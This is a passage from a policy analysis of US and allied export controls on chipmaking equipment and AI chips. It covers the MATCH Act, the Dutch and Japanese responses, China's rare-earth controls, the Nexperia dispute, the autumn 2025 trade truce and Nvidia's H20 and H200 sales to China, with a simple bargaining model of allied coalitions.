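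The evidence so far supports both arguments, for different products. The controls have held down China's output of advanced chips, and they have probably helped its equipment makers in fields other than lithography. The House Select Committee on the CCP accepts part of the second point. It argues that narrow controls let Chinese firms replace a few foreign machines at a time while they learn from busy factories that still run mostly on imported equipment. It proposes banning nearly all equipment for making chips of 40 nanometres or below, so that China would have to replace everything at once. That might well work for some years, but ASML and Tokyo Electron would lose most of the Chinese sales that made the original agreement tolerable.

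## The MATCH Act, a US bill to make allies align

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act is a bill before the US Congress that would give allied countries a deadline to match American controls on chipmaking equipment for China. If an ally missed the deadline, the United States would apply its own controls to that country's firms. The bill's sponsors want to close gaps in the 2023 agreement, mainly sales of older immersion DUV machines, servicing and components. By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to put the bill in the annual defence bill, but neither chamber had voted on the final text.

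### The equipment and factories it covers

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) requires the Commerce and State departments to draw up a list of equipment and a list of factories within 60 days of enactment.

A machine or component goes on the equipment list if no "country of concern" (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea) makes a comparable one in large enough volume to meet 75% of the four countries' combined demand. A product counts as comparable if advanced chipmakers elsewhere, weighing cost, speed, reliability and precision, would be at least as willing to use it as the market leader's. If Chinese firms made enough etching machines of some type to meet 80% of that demand, but chipmakers abroad still clearly preferred Lam's, that type would stay on the list. The Senate text applies this test as of the day of enactment, so a machine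 would apparently stay listed even after Chinese firms had caught up. Some equipment goes on the list automatically, including every immersion DUV machine and the tools that make vertical connections through stacked memory chips.

The factory list covers any Chinese-owned plant that makes advanced chips. It also covers all Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment and every plant, however old its technology, that belongs to SMIC, Huawei, the foundry Hua Hong, or the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Lawmakers fear that these companies buy machines for older plants and later move them to advanced ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). The list extends to affiliates and to companies that have a joint venture or research agreement with any of the named firms. Taken literally, this could include foreign companies.

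The bill would bar listed equipment from China, except at existing foreign-owned factories such as Samsung's in Xi'an. Listed factories could receive almost nothing, because the bill covers any product with American content or a chip presumably made with American technology, which includes nearly every machine with electronics.

### The deadline and the test

American officials would start negotiating with allies on the day of enactment. After 150 days, they would have to certify for each supplier country either that it had put equivalent controls into force or that diplomacy had failed. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally was taking concrete steps towards such controls and the United States had acted to prevent stockpiling.

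An ally meets the bill's standard if it refuses licences for the listed equipment and for exports to the listed factories, or has other policies with "the same practical effect". The Netherlands and Japan could therefore keep laws that do not name China, as long as they refuse Chinese applicants. Only American officials would judge whether an ally meets the standard, and the bill gives the ally no right of appeal.

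If an ally fails to adopt its own controls, the Commerce Department must extend American controls to the ally's equipment, either directly or by restricting the use of essential American components. It must also require a licence for servicing at the listed factories. The department may lift the American controls once the ally has adopted its own, but must restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally has materially weakened its controls.

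The House Foreign Affairs Committee worked from a different text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

| | Senate bill, April 2026 | House committee text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| What triggers US controls on an ally | A finding that diplomacy has failed and delay would harm national security | The absence of a finding that all allies have aligned |
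| Chinese chipmakers covered by name | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong, Huawei | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, if already under US restrictions |
| Servicing at listed factories | Licence required, with a policy of refusal | Licence required |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

The House and Senate versions differ in an important way when an administration does not act. Under the House text, inaction leads to controls. The Senate text would let an administration avoid confronting the Netherlands by never making the finding, although it would then miss a legal deadline. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in a newsletter on Chinese technology, nevertheless describes the two versions as identical in substance.

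The Senate's 150-day deadline looks too short for an ally to put new rules into force. After the understanding of January 2023, Japan took about six months to do so and the Netherlands about seven. If the president signed the act at the end of December 2026, the Senate deadline would fall at the end of May 2027, or late August with the full extension. The House deadline would fall in late August, or late October if extended. Chinese buyers would have five to ten months to stock up, much as they did in 2023.

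### From April to December 2026

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the House bill on 2 April with ten cosponsors from both parties. The Senate version followed on 13 April, and its sponsors included Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader. The House committee approved its version of the bill 36 to 8 on 22 April, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank.

The sponsors then tried to attach the measure to the annual defence bill. In June, Baumgartner offered a version for the House bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would have let officials certify an ally's controls to Congress confidentially. This would suit governments that fear Chinese retaliation, and the 2023 understanding had worked in a similar way.

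The Senate failed to open debate on its defence bill in a 50 to 46 vote, and a week later, on 22 July, the House narrowly passed its own, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. By late August, the Senate's version included the MATCH Act and two related bills, and American Compass described its MATCH text as stronger than the House's. Chalfant (2026) reported in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* that the White House and the technology industry opposed all three.

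Support grew in November after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and a customer suspected of diverting chips to China. Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both backed adding chip restrictions to the final bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Banking Committee, gave the last approval the sponsors needed.

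Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported the next day that the negotiators had changed little except the provision on servicing. The act would no longer ban companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines, but they would need American permission. This is close to the House committee's wording and gives much of the decision back to the administration, which could approve most applications or almost none. The negotiators had not yet published the final text. The White House often lobbies for changes at this stage, though Congress has passed a defence bill in each of the past fifty years.

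The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell and comparable chips to China, and would restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad. Eastland says the ban would last at least 18 months, whereas Lau and colleagues describe the ban in the November draft as permanent. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia and other companies had called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but Nvidia has since told some overseas customers to install tracking software.

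### The sponsors' case

Supporters' main argument is that allied firms are backfilling, or taking sales that American firms have to forgo. In its *STATEMENT* supporting the bill, the Vandenberg Coalition complains that Dutch and Japanese companies can sell and service tools where American ones cannot. The toolmakers' sales figures for 2022 to 2024 support the backfilling claim, at least for Tokyo Electron.

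John Moolenaar, a House cosponsor, therefore wants "a level playing field for U.S. and allied toolmakers", as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar, Huizenga offer bill to protect America’s chip making leadership*. The House text goes further than the Senate's in seeking equal treatment. It says that nothing in the act directs officials to subject American firms to controls that allies do not match in practice. It also suggests removing the licence exemptions that allied countries have had since December 2024.

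The bill could have its largest effect through its restrictions on servicing. *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), an article in the Dutch technology publication IO+, reports that CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. A ban on new sales would therefore hurt them slowly. IO+ expects Chinese factories' output to deteriorate within 12 to 18 months if ASML stops maintaining the machines. ChinaTalk cites experts who think the machines could stop working altogether within a year.

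ChinaTalk also explains why this might not happen. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their service engineers in China, and those engineers could take jobs with the factories if the two companies left. Spare parts would be harder to replace. A DUV machine regularly needs new lasers, which come from Cymer, an ASML subsidiary, or from Gigaphoton of Japan. It is unclear whether either could deliver them if ASML could not service the machine. A Chinese company, RSLaser, might supply substitutes. A servicing ban would probably reduce output and raise costs, with the worst effects in lithography, where China has the fewest alternatives.

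Finally, supporters think allies need a deadline. According to ChinaTalk, Congress has lost patience waiting for the Netherlands and Japan to follow American controls. A statute would also stay in force if White House policy changed, so neither allies nor China could expect the next president to drop the controls.

### The Dutch, the EU and Japan

The Dutch foreign ministry calls the bill's reach into other countries "unacceptable" and insists that each state should decide its own export controls, IO+ reports. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, and the foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, raised the complaint in Washington. On 25 November, the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that the government was working to ensure that the act "will not be passed", Zhang (2026) reports in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*.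 Members of the Dutch parliament back the government, and some want protective measures at European level, the Chinese technology site 快科技 reports in *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026).

The Dutch accept controls in principle but prefer to judge applications case by case, which a policy of refusal would end. Two members of the European Parliament, Bart Groothuis of the Netherlands and Bernd Lange of Germany, have criticised the bill as selective because it targets ASML's machines while American firms such as Nvidia are allowed to sell advanced chips to China. The AI Overwatch Act would partly address this criticism by stopping sales of Nvidia's best chips there.

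CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* describes the legal and political obstacles in the Netherlands and Japan. Both governments imposed controls beyond the Wassenaar list in 2023, so the paper's claim that neither can do so is too strong. New legal powers, such as broad controls on servicing, would be harder to establish, and CSIS expects them to require slow and demanding legislation. It says Japan, like the Netherlands, prefers multilateral agreements to unilateral measures, and that Japan is less inclined to cooperate after President Trump's recent comments about the country. Japan has said much less in public than the Netherlands.

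CSIS also doubts that Washington has the staff to negotiate. BIS has lost many experienced people, including some who worked on earlier deals. If few officials can compare Dutch and Japanese licensing with American practice, a short deadline is more likely to lead to the penalty than to an agreement.

### Industry's objections and ASML's exposure

Press figures for ASML's dependence on China differ. Zhang reports that China provided 29.1% of the company's net sales in 2025, and that ASML expects about 20% in 2026. IO+ gives 33% for 2025 and CSIS 27%. The 33% probably excludes servicing. On total sales of €32.7 billion, 29.1% is about €9.5 billion.

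ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%. The lost revenue would be nearly three-quarters of the Chinese business ASML expects in 2026, so the estimate probably assumes that customers would also stop buying machines that nobody could maintain. The December change to the servicing provision makes a loss that large less likely. China's share of ASML's revenue was falling even without the act, from 36% in 2024, so the company has less to lose than it did two years ago.

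Dassen also argues that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing machines. China is already pursuing this through a December 2025 rule that, according to CSIS, requires chip factories to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers. ChinaTalk places Chinese etching and deposition tools at or near the standard that advanced production needs, so a ban on foreign tools in those areas would mostly give Chinese suppliers the remaining customers. Dassen's argument is weakest for lithography machines, which ASML sells, because domestic production meets only about 1% of China's needs.

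Memory chip prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, and CSIS warns that cutting off CXMT and YMTC would push them higher, including for American data centres. China could also retaliate against European manufacturers that depend on its raw materials.

Some critics want the president to stay free to bargain. CSIS points out that a legal mandate would limit the administration's room to negotiate with Beijing while it is trying to keep a trade truce. A president who can relax controls can trade them for concessions such as access to Chinese minerals. But allies know this too, so they have less reason to give up sales for a policy Washington may bargain away.

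### When a threat produces alignment

In the two-supplier example, writing American controls into law would commit A to withholding regardless of what B does. B would then receive 4 a year if it joins and 12 if it sells, but the bill adds a threat that A will stop B's sales by force.

Let *e* be the chance that A carries out the threat, and *F* the extra cost to B of being forced, such as fines, lost American parts, or American officials deciding its licences. If A acts, B ends up withholding anyway and receives 4 − *F*. If A does not act, B receives 12. B will join voluntarily only if

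4 > *e*(4 − *F*) + (1 − *e*) × 12, which simplifies to *e* > 8/(8 + *F*).

If *F* is zero, *e* would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. If A threatens only to impose the same controls that B could impose itself, B has no reason to move first, because it can keep selling until A acts and be no worse off afterwards. B joins only if it thinks the chance of enforcement is above 80% when *F* is 2, or above 50% when *F* is 8.

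Chinese retaliation means the US threat must be more credible to make B join by choice. If China punishes B for joining voluntarily, with a loss of *R*, but spares it when Washington has forced it, the condition becomes *e* > (8 + *R*)/(8 + *F*). Once *R* is as large as *F*, B is better off refusing until it is forced, however credible the threat, because it can then tell Beijing that it had no choice. Berendsen's remarks in Beijing fit this pattern, although the Dutch objection to foreign jurisdiction is long-standing and probably sincere.

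Payments have the opposite effect. If A offers B 4 to join and *F* is 8, then without retaliation, a 25% chance of enforcement is enough for B to join. The Senate bill calls for "positive incentives" and for officials to assess them, but it provides no money and specifies no concessions.

Washington could try to raise *F* instead. Cymer, in San Diego, makes lasers for ASML, so the United States could in theory cripple ASML by cutting off its supply of parts. But TSMC, Samsung, Intel and Micron all depend on ASML's machines, so this harshest penalty would damage the American chip supply too. A narrower measure, such as barring American lasers from machines that go to China, would be a more credible threat, but it is also milder and would leave the Netherlands more reason to wait.

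American pressure has worked best when it was private and the ally could act under its own law, as the Dutch did over EUV. It failed in the Soviet pipeline dispute of 1982, when European governments ordered their firms to disobey the US. The MATCH Act combines both methods by letting allies adopt their own rules and publicly threatening them if they don't. Confidential certification, as in Baumgartner's June text, would make it easier for allies to adopt those rules.

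### Non-enforcement and the EU Blocking Statute

If the act passes, the Dutch government can still ask the administration not to enforce it, which in the example is an attempt to lower *e*. The request might succeed, because the White House opposed the bill in August and ChinaTalk expects the administration to enforce no more than the bare minimum. Officials could accept weak Dutch controls as having the same practical effect, or approve most servicing licences. The House text would apply a provision of existing export law that largely shields such decisions from court challenges, so an American toolmaker would struggle to sue for stricter enforcement.

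Congress would be a bigger problem for the Dutch. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and have promised to investigate how the administration handled chip exports. Even without pressure from Congress, ASML would have little security if the Commerce Department issued the rules but informally chose not to apply them. A later administration could still punish violations, and cautious banks and suppliers might refuse to take part in the sales.

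The EU could instead use its Blocking Statute, which it adopted in 1996 against American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute forbids EU companies from complying with the foreign laws listed in its annex. It also stops European courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on those laws, and lets companies sue in Europe to recover damages. The European Commission could add the MATCH Act to the annex unless the European Parliament or the member states objected.

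The statute has a poor record of keeping European companies in a market that the United States wants them to leave. In 2018, the Commission extended it to cover the sanctions on Iran that President Trump had just restored. Total, the French oil company, still left a large Iranian gas project, because losing access to American banks and investors would have cost it far more than any European penalty. In 2021, the EU's highest court ruled that a company may end a contract with a sanctioned customer without giving reasons, but that if the evidence suggests it did so to obey the American law, it must prove otherwise.

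ASML would be in an even weaker position than Total, since it needs American parts to build its machines. The statute allows a company to ask for permission to comply with US law if refusing would seriously damage its interests, and ASML would have a strong case. Without permission, it could face penalties in Europe if it complied and in the United States if it refused. China has its own blocking rules, and IO+ notes that ASML could also face legal risks under them if it stopped servicing Chinese customers.

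Invoking the statute might still strengthen the Dutch bargaining position, because it would turn a dispute with one small country into a dispute with the EU. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since 2023, could do more by allowing tariffs and other countermeasures against a state that uses trade pressure to force a policy on a member. The cost would then fall on the United States rather than ASML. But the member states would have to agree by a qualified majority, and many of them depend on American protection and have no toolmaker to defend.

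## Rare earths, Nexperia and Nvidia's sales to China

In 2025, China used export controls against the United States and its allies. It restricted rare earths, which factories worldwide need for magnets, and for about a month it blocked exports of basic chips made by Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company based in the Netherlands. The United States then suspended one of its export controls in a trade truce, and soon after let Nvidia sell China a more powerful AI chip. The allies that had joined the American chip controls took no part in either decision.

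### Rare earths and the goods that need them

Rare earths are 17 metallic elements that are fairly common in the earth's crust but seldom concentrated enough to mine at a profit. They are hard to separate from one another because they are chemically similar. Magnets account for about 95% of consumption by value, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). The strongest magnets consist mainly of neodymium, iron and boron, often with some dysprosium or terbium to improve performance. Manufacturers use these magnets in electric cars, wind turbines, industrial motors, aircraft, weapons and data centres. Chip factories also use rare earths in sputtering targets, which are blocks of material from which a machine knocks off atoms to coat a wafer.

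In 2024, China mined 60% of the rare earths used in magnets, refined 91% of them and made 94% of the strongest type of magnet, up from about half in 2005. Its share of refining fell to 85% in 2025 as plants opened in the United States and Malaysia, and could fall to 70% by 2035 if planned projects stay on schedule, according to Hiru News' *China's rare earth curbs put trillions at risk, says IEA*. Magnets will take longer to replace because companies have planned much less magnet-making capacity outside China.

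China had already used other minerals in the dispute over chips. In 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium. In December 2024, just after the Biden administration extended its controls on chipmaking equipment, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China produces 99% of the world's raw gallium, according to US government estimates cited in The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*.

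On 4 April 2025, during a dispute over American tariffs, China began to require licences for exports of seven heavy rare earths and of magnets containing them. Although this was not an outright ban, slow licensing caused exports to fall sharply in April and May, and some carmakers in the United States and Europe cut output or temporarily closed factories. China eventually granted licences and volumes recovered, but the IEA's *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025) reports that European prices reached up to six times those in China.

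### How China's controls resemble the American ones

On 9 October 2025, China announced much broader controls. It added five elements, effective 8 November, including holmium, which magnet makers had begun using in place of those restricted in April. It also restricted equipment for refining rare earths, which would have slowed the building of refineries outside China. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that this was the first time China had used its own versions of the American de minimis and foreign direct product rules.

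Under China's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (MOFCOM, 2025), a foreign company would have needed a Chinese permit from 1 December to export a listed magnet, sputtering target or component containing such magnets if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value. Companies would also have needed a permit for listed goods made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology. The 0.1% rule would have covered a $1,000 motor component containing $1 worth of Chinese dysprosium. The usual American limit of 25% would cover a component at that price only if it contained more than $250 of controlled American content.

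Chinese officials would in principle have refused permits for foreign military users, companies on China's control lists, and subsidiaries at least 50% owned by those companies. They would have decided case by case on goods for making processors of 14 nanometres or smaller or memory with at least 256 layers, or for developing AI with potential military uses. The chip thresholds were close to those the United States set in October 2022, and would have let Beijing slow foreign chipmaking at about the level where Washington was trying to slow China's.

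The main difference is the range of goods. According to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025), the Chinese rules covered a wide range of commercial products regardless of their national security uses. The rules would also have been hard to enforce. Each seller would have had to declare to the next buyer what share of the product's value came from Chinese rare earths, so Beijing would have relied on foreign firms to trace tiny amounts of metal through many suppliers. China suspended the rules before the part that applied abroad took effect, so nobody knows how well this would have worked.

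The IEA estimates that full enforcement of the rare earth controls would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, including more than $1.5 trillion each in the United States and Europe. This is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because it assumes full enforcement and counts the entire value of products that depend on rare earths, such as cars. The remedies look cheap by comparison. The IEA puts the net operating cost of a stockpile covering a year of exposed imports at about $200 million, and the investment needed to meet demand outside China at about $60 billion over ten years. But a new mine takes about eight years to open, so importers will remain exposed for some time.

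### The American rule on affiliates

A Chinese ministry spokesman presented the October controls partly as a response to an American rule issued ten days earlier. Until then, Entity List restrictions on a company did not apply to its legally separate subsidiaries. A listed company could therefore set up a new firm and keep buying until BIS found and listed that firm too.

BIS closed this gap on 29 September 2025 with the affiliates rule, which automatically applied Entity List restrictions to any foreign company owned at least 50% by listed companies, directly or indirectly (Federal Register, 2025). BIS added the stakes together, so a firm owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another was covered. Exporters had to establish who owned their customers and could be liable even for good-faith mistakes. BIS allowed certain transactions with these affiliates to continue until 28 November.

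An affiliate could ask for an exemption, but American officials could not easily promise one. A committee from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments, and sometimes the Treasury, runs the Entity List. The committee can add a company by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one or change its entry, so a single department could keep an allied country's firm restricted.

### The Nexperia dispute

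Nexperia makes simple chips that control things like airbags and lighting in cars. It was once part of the Dutch electronics company Philips, and the Chinese technology group Wingtech bought it in 2018. More than 70% of its chips go through China for assembly, testing or packaging, according to *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination* (Tan, 2026). Carmakers could not quickly switch suppliers because they must first certify that a replacement chip is reliable enough.

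The United States put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024 but did not list Nexperia. The Dutch government knew well before September 2025 that this would probably change. In June, American officials told the Dutch foreign ministry that Zhang Xuezheng, Nexperia's chief executive and Wingtech's founder, was an obstacle to an exemption, a message Tan compares to a ransom note. According to court documents Tan cites, Dutch officials told Nexperia it might be exempted if it removed Zhang.

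On 30 September, the day after the affiliates rule took effect, the Dutch government used a Cold War emergency law to take control of Nexperia. The order let the economics minister block company decisions but left Wingtech as the owner. In early October, a commercial court in Amsterdam suspended Zhang over claims of mismanagement and put Wingtech's voting rights under an independent administrator. The government denied that it had acted under American pressure, and it had other reasons for concern. The court later found signs that Zhang had stopped honouring agreements with the economics ministry and restricted the powers of European managers, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. But it also found signs that he had changed the company's strategy "under the threat of upcoming sanctions", so the American rule probably influenced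 both Zhang and the Dutch government.

On 4 October, China barred Nexperia's Chinese plant and its subcontractors from exporting. The Dutch government did not announce its own order until 12 October, so China learned of it before most of Nexperia's customers did, presumably from Wingtech. The American rule, the Dutch order and the Chinese block all came within six days, so it is hard to tell whether China was mainly punishing the United States or the Netherlands. It is also unclear whether Dutch ministers had expected the block. If they had, they did little to prepare the car industry.

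By late October, Volvo and Volkswagen were warning of factory closures. Honda stopped making some models, and Mercedes-Benz searched for other suppliers. Most of the damage therefore fell on German, Swedish and Japanese companies, whose governments had taken no part in the decision about Nexperia.

A bargain between Washington and Beijing ended the block. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October, the White House announced that China would let Nexperia's Chinese factories resume exports, and China began to do so on 1 November. The Dutch government gave up its control of the company later that month, calling this a "show of goodwill".

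The company stayed divided. Nexperia's headquarters stopped sending silicon wafers to the Chinese factory, saying that managers there were ignoring its instructions, and European carmakers could not work around the resulting shortage until January 2026. In February, the Amsterdam court ordered a formal investigation and kept Zhang suspended. Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reports that Nexperia sued its owner, Wingtech, in the Netherlands that November. The court then ordered Wingtech to withdraw certain claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech holds that the order has no effect there, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026), a report in Chinese state media. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the court-appointed officials running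 Nexperia are now looking for investors. Wingtech claims that these officials proposed separating the Chinese business from the rest, which they deny.

### The truce of autumn 2025

The agreement in South Korea also covered tariffs, farm goods and the chemicals used to make fentanyl. In the main exchange, China paused its new controls on rare-earth magnets and the United States paused its affiliates rule, according to the White House account in Hindustan Times' *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes*. In autumn 2026, the two governments extended the main suspensions by two months.

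| Who suspended it | Measure | Suspended until | Extended to |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Affiliates rule | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China | October 2025 controls on rare earths, batteries and very hard industrial materials | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China | Ban on dual-use exports to 16 American companies and institutions | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
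| China | Extra 24% tariff on American goods | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |

The United States also cut its fentanyl tariff by ten percentage points and paused measures against Chinese shipping. China promised to end its investigations of American chip companies and to buy at least 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year until 2028.

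The White House overstated what China had conceded. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), treats China's promise of general licences, which cover many shipments at once, as the "de facto removal" of controls dating back to 2023. But China kept its licensing requirements and its ban on exports to American military users, according to Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Beijing could therefore slow exports again without announcing anything new.

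The United States made a limited concession. BIS suspended the affiliates rule when it was six weeks old, but kept the older controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines. It expected the suspension to spare exporters only 245 licence applications over the year, though many firms would probably have stopped dealing with affected customers instead of applying. Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) set the restrictions to return on 10 November 2026 unless officials acted again. Shortly before that date, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension.

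By then each side was accusing the other of breaking its word. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, urged China to carry out its commitments "fully and immediately", and a former American official told The National that some in the government thought China had "overpromised and underdelivered", particularly on critical minerals (*China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, 2026). On 16 November, days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, BIS issued its rule on remote access to chips in foreign data centres. China's commerce ministry complained that the rule violated the leaders' understandings, and threatened countermeasures. Yet on 24 November it extended the suspension of its minerals ban.

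The truce has therefore not given China the veto over new American controls that some critics feared. But the latest extensions are short, so Washington must now weigh each new control against the risk of losing its supply of magnets a few weeks later.

### Nvidia's H20 and H200

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for Chinese customers after BIS tightened its limits in 2023. The Trump administration stopped sales of the chip in April 2025 but reversed the decision in July. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the reversal to talks with China over magnets. In August, Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15% of its revenue from AI chip sales in China. Critics objected that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that charging the seller a fee does not remove a risk to national security.

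Beijing then discouraged the purchases that Washington had just allowed. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20 and urged companies to buy domestic chips, and Nvidia sold very few H20s.

In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says he checks out Nvidia memes* cites an estimate that the H200 performs about twice as well as the H20, but its total processing performance (TPP) is almost seven times as high, at about 16,000 against 2,400. Memory speed matters a great deal for running finished models, and the H20's memory is nearly as fast as the H200's. Training depends more on the number of operations a chip can perform, so the H200's advantage is larger there.

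BIS moved the H200 to case-by-case review in January 2026, with a limit on volume and checks on customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* also lists independent testing in the United States and a 25% tariff on chips that enter the country before going on to China. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so sending it through the United States for testing lets the US government collect an import duty, which is probably easier to defend in court than a share of export revenue.

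Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing restricted imports. In July 2026, Congress heard that H200 shipments to China had been "minimal". Sales then picked up, and Nvidia's revenue from licensed chips of the H200's generation reached $2.4 billion in the three months to 25 October. By November, several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. Roughly 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not let them into the mainland, according to a Reuters report carried by Republic World, *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

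On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason. Chinese import limits could explain the decision, as could the scandal that had forced out Jensen Huang the week before. An analyst quoted in CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* thought Nvidia wanted to reassure regulators. Huang returned as chief executive on 23 November, but as of early December Nvidia had not announced that it would resume sales. Congress was also moving to ban newer chips.

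### The case for selling and the case against

Nvidia's $2.4 billion in revenue from China was only about 2% of its sales that quarter, and a 25% tariff on the full amount would have raised $600 million for the US government. The potential Chinese market is much larger, but American officials cannot open it while Beijing limits imports.

Supporters of the sales care more about keeping China dependent on American technology. Huang argues that if American chipmakers are excluded from China, their customers will turn to Chinese rivals. Chinese developers who use Nvidia chips also write their programs for Nvidia's software, which makes switching harder later. Every order Huawei receives, meanwhile, helps fund its next design. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said in January that controlled sales of the H200 "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

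China's conduct suggests that it takes this argument seriously. In TPP, 600,000 H200s equal about 750,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, or two and a half times the number of Ascend chips SemiAnalysis forecast for China in 2026. Beijing kept that much computing power out of the country while its AI companies were short of chips, most likely to protect demand for domestic ones.

The policy of dependence was unlikely to work, because a seller can make a customer dependent only if the customer's government allows it. Beijing could let in enough H200s to ease the shortage at its leading AI companies and block the rest, so that China gained computing power while Huawei kept its buyers. When domestic chipmakers cannot meet demand, the chips China lets in mostly add to its supply instead of replacing Huawei's.

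That is the main argument against the sales. Even the 10,000 H200s that a single company received would make a cluster more than 13 times the size at which the November 2026 rule begins to restrict remote access. The sales matter less if the United States keeps its lead in newer chips, and the volume that reached China was modest. On the figures so far, they increased China's capability by a limited amount and did almost nothing to increase its dependence on US chips.

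The other objection is that the sales were unfair to allies. TSMC needs ASML's EUV machines to make the H200, and the Netherlands had agreed not to let ASML sell those machines to China. Tan argues that by allowing China to buy chips made with the same technology, Washington signalled that it expected its allies to carry a burden it would not share. He probably exaggerates the Dutch sacrifice, since ASML's sales to China grew for two years after the 2023 agreement. But the complaint about fairness applies even if the loss was small, because Washington was asking the Dutch to restrict more of ASML's sales while it licensed more of Nvidia's.

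### Retaliation and exemptions in the two-supplier example

The two-supplier example shows how these pressures combine. If A will resume selling whenever B does, B needs a payment of more than 2 to join, and A can afford up to 6. Suppose the target punishes B for joining, costing B 2 a year. Suppose also that A exempts some of its own firms' sales, which earn A 1 a year and remove a quarter of the value of denial for both suppliers.

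| | B needs more than | A can pay up to |
|---|---|---|
| No retaliation or exemption | 2 | 6 |
| The target punishes B | 4 | 6 |
| A exempts its own sales | 3 | 4 |
| Both | 5 | 4 |

The two suppliers can still reach a bargain if they face only one of these problems. If they face both, B needs more than A gains from the whole arrangement, and the coalition fails even though neither supplier is less worried about the target than before.

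The example simplifies the Dutch case. China blocked Nexperia's exports after the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned company, but did nothing comparable when the Netherlands restricted ASML's machines in 2023. Still, the episode showed other governments that China can find a cheap product that a particular ally cannot do without, and that withholding it may also harm that ally's neighbours. Japan had a similar experience in January 2026, when China tightened controls on dual-use exports to it during a dispute over Taiwan.

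Tan proposes that allies answer such pressure together. If China had known that blocking Nexperia would lead the United States, Europe and others to withhold machine tools, chemicals and aircraft parts, it might have held back. The United States and the EU each buy about 15% of China's exports, so the threat would be serious. But every ally would have to accept further losses to help the one under attack, and China could retaliate by restricting rare earths. In October 2025, the United States settled with Beijing within three weeks of the new rare-earth controls, so smaller allies have reason to doubt that it would hold out longer for them.

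They did benefit from that settlement, which restarted Nexperia's exports, and none of them has dropped its chip controls. EU members agreed on further common controls in April 2026, but they had worked these out among themselves. The Dutch government still resists American demands to restrict ASML further, and Washington will find the charge of unfairness harder to answer if Nvidia's licensed sales resume.

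## Who may import AI chips under the AI Diffusion Rule and the Gulf agreements

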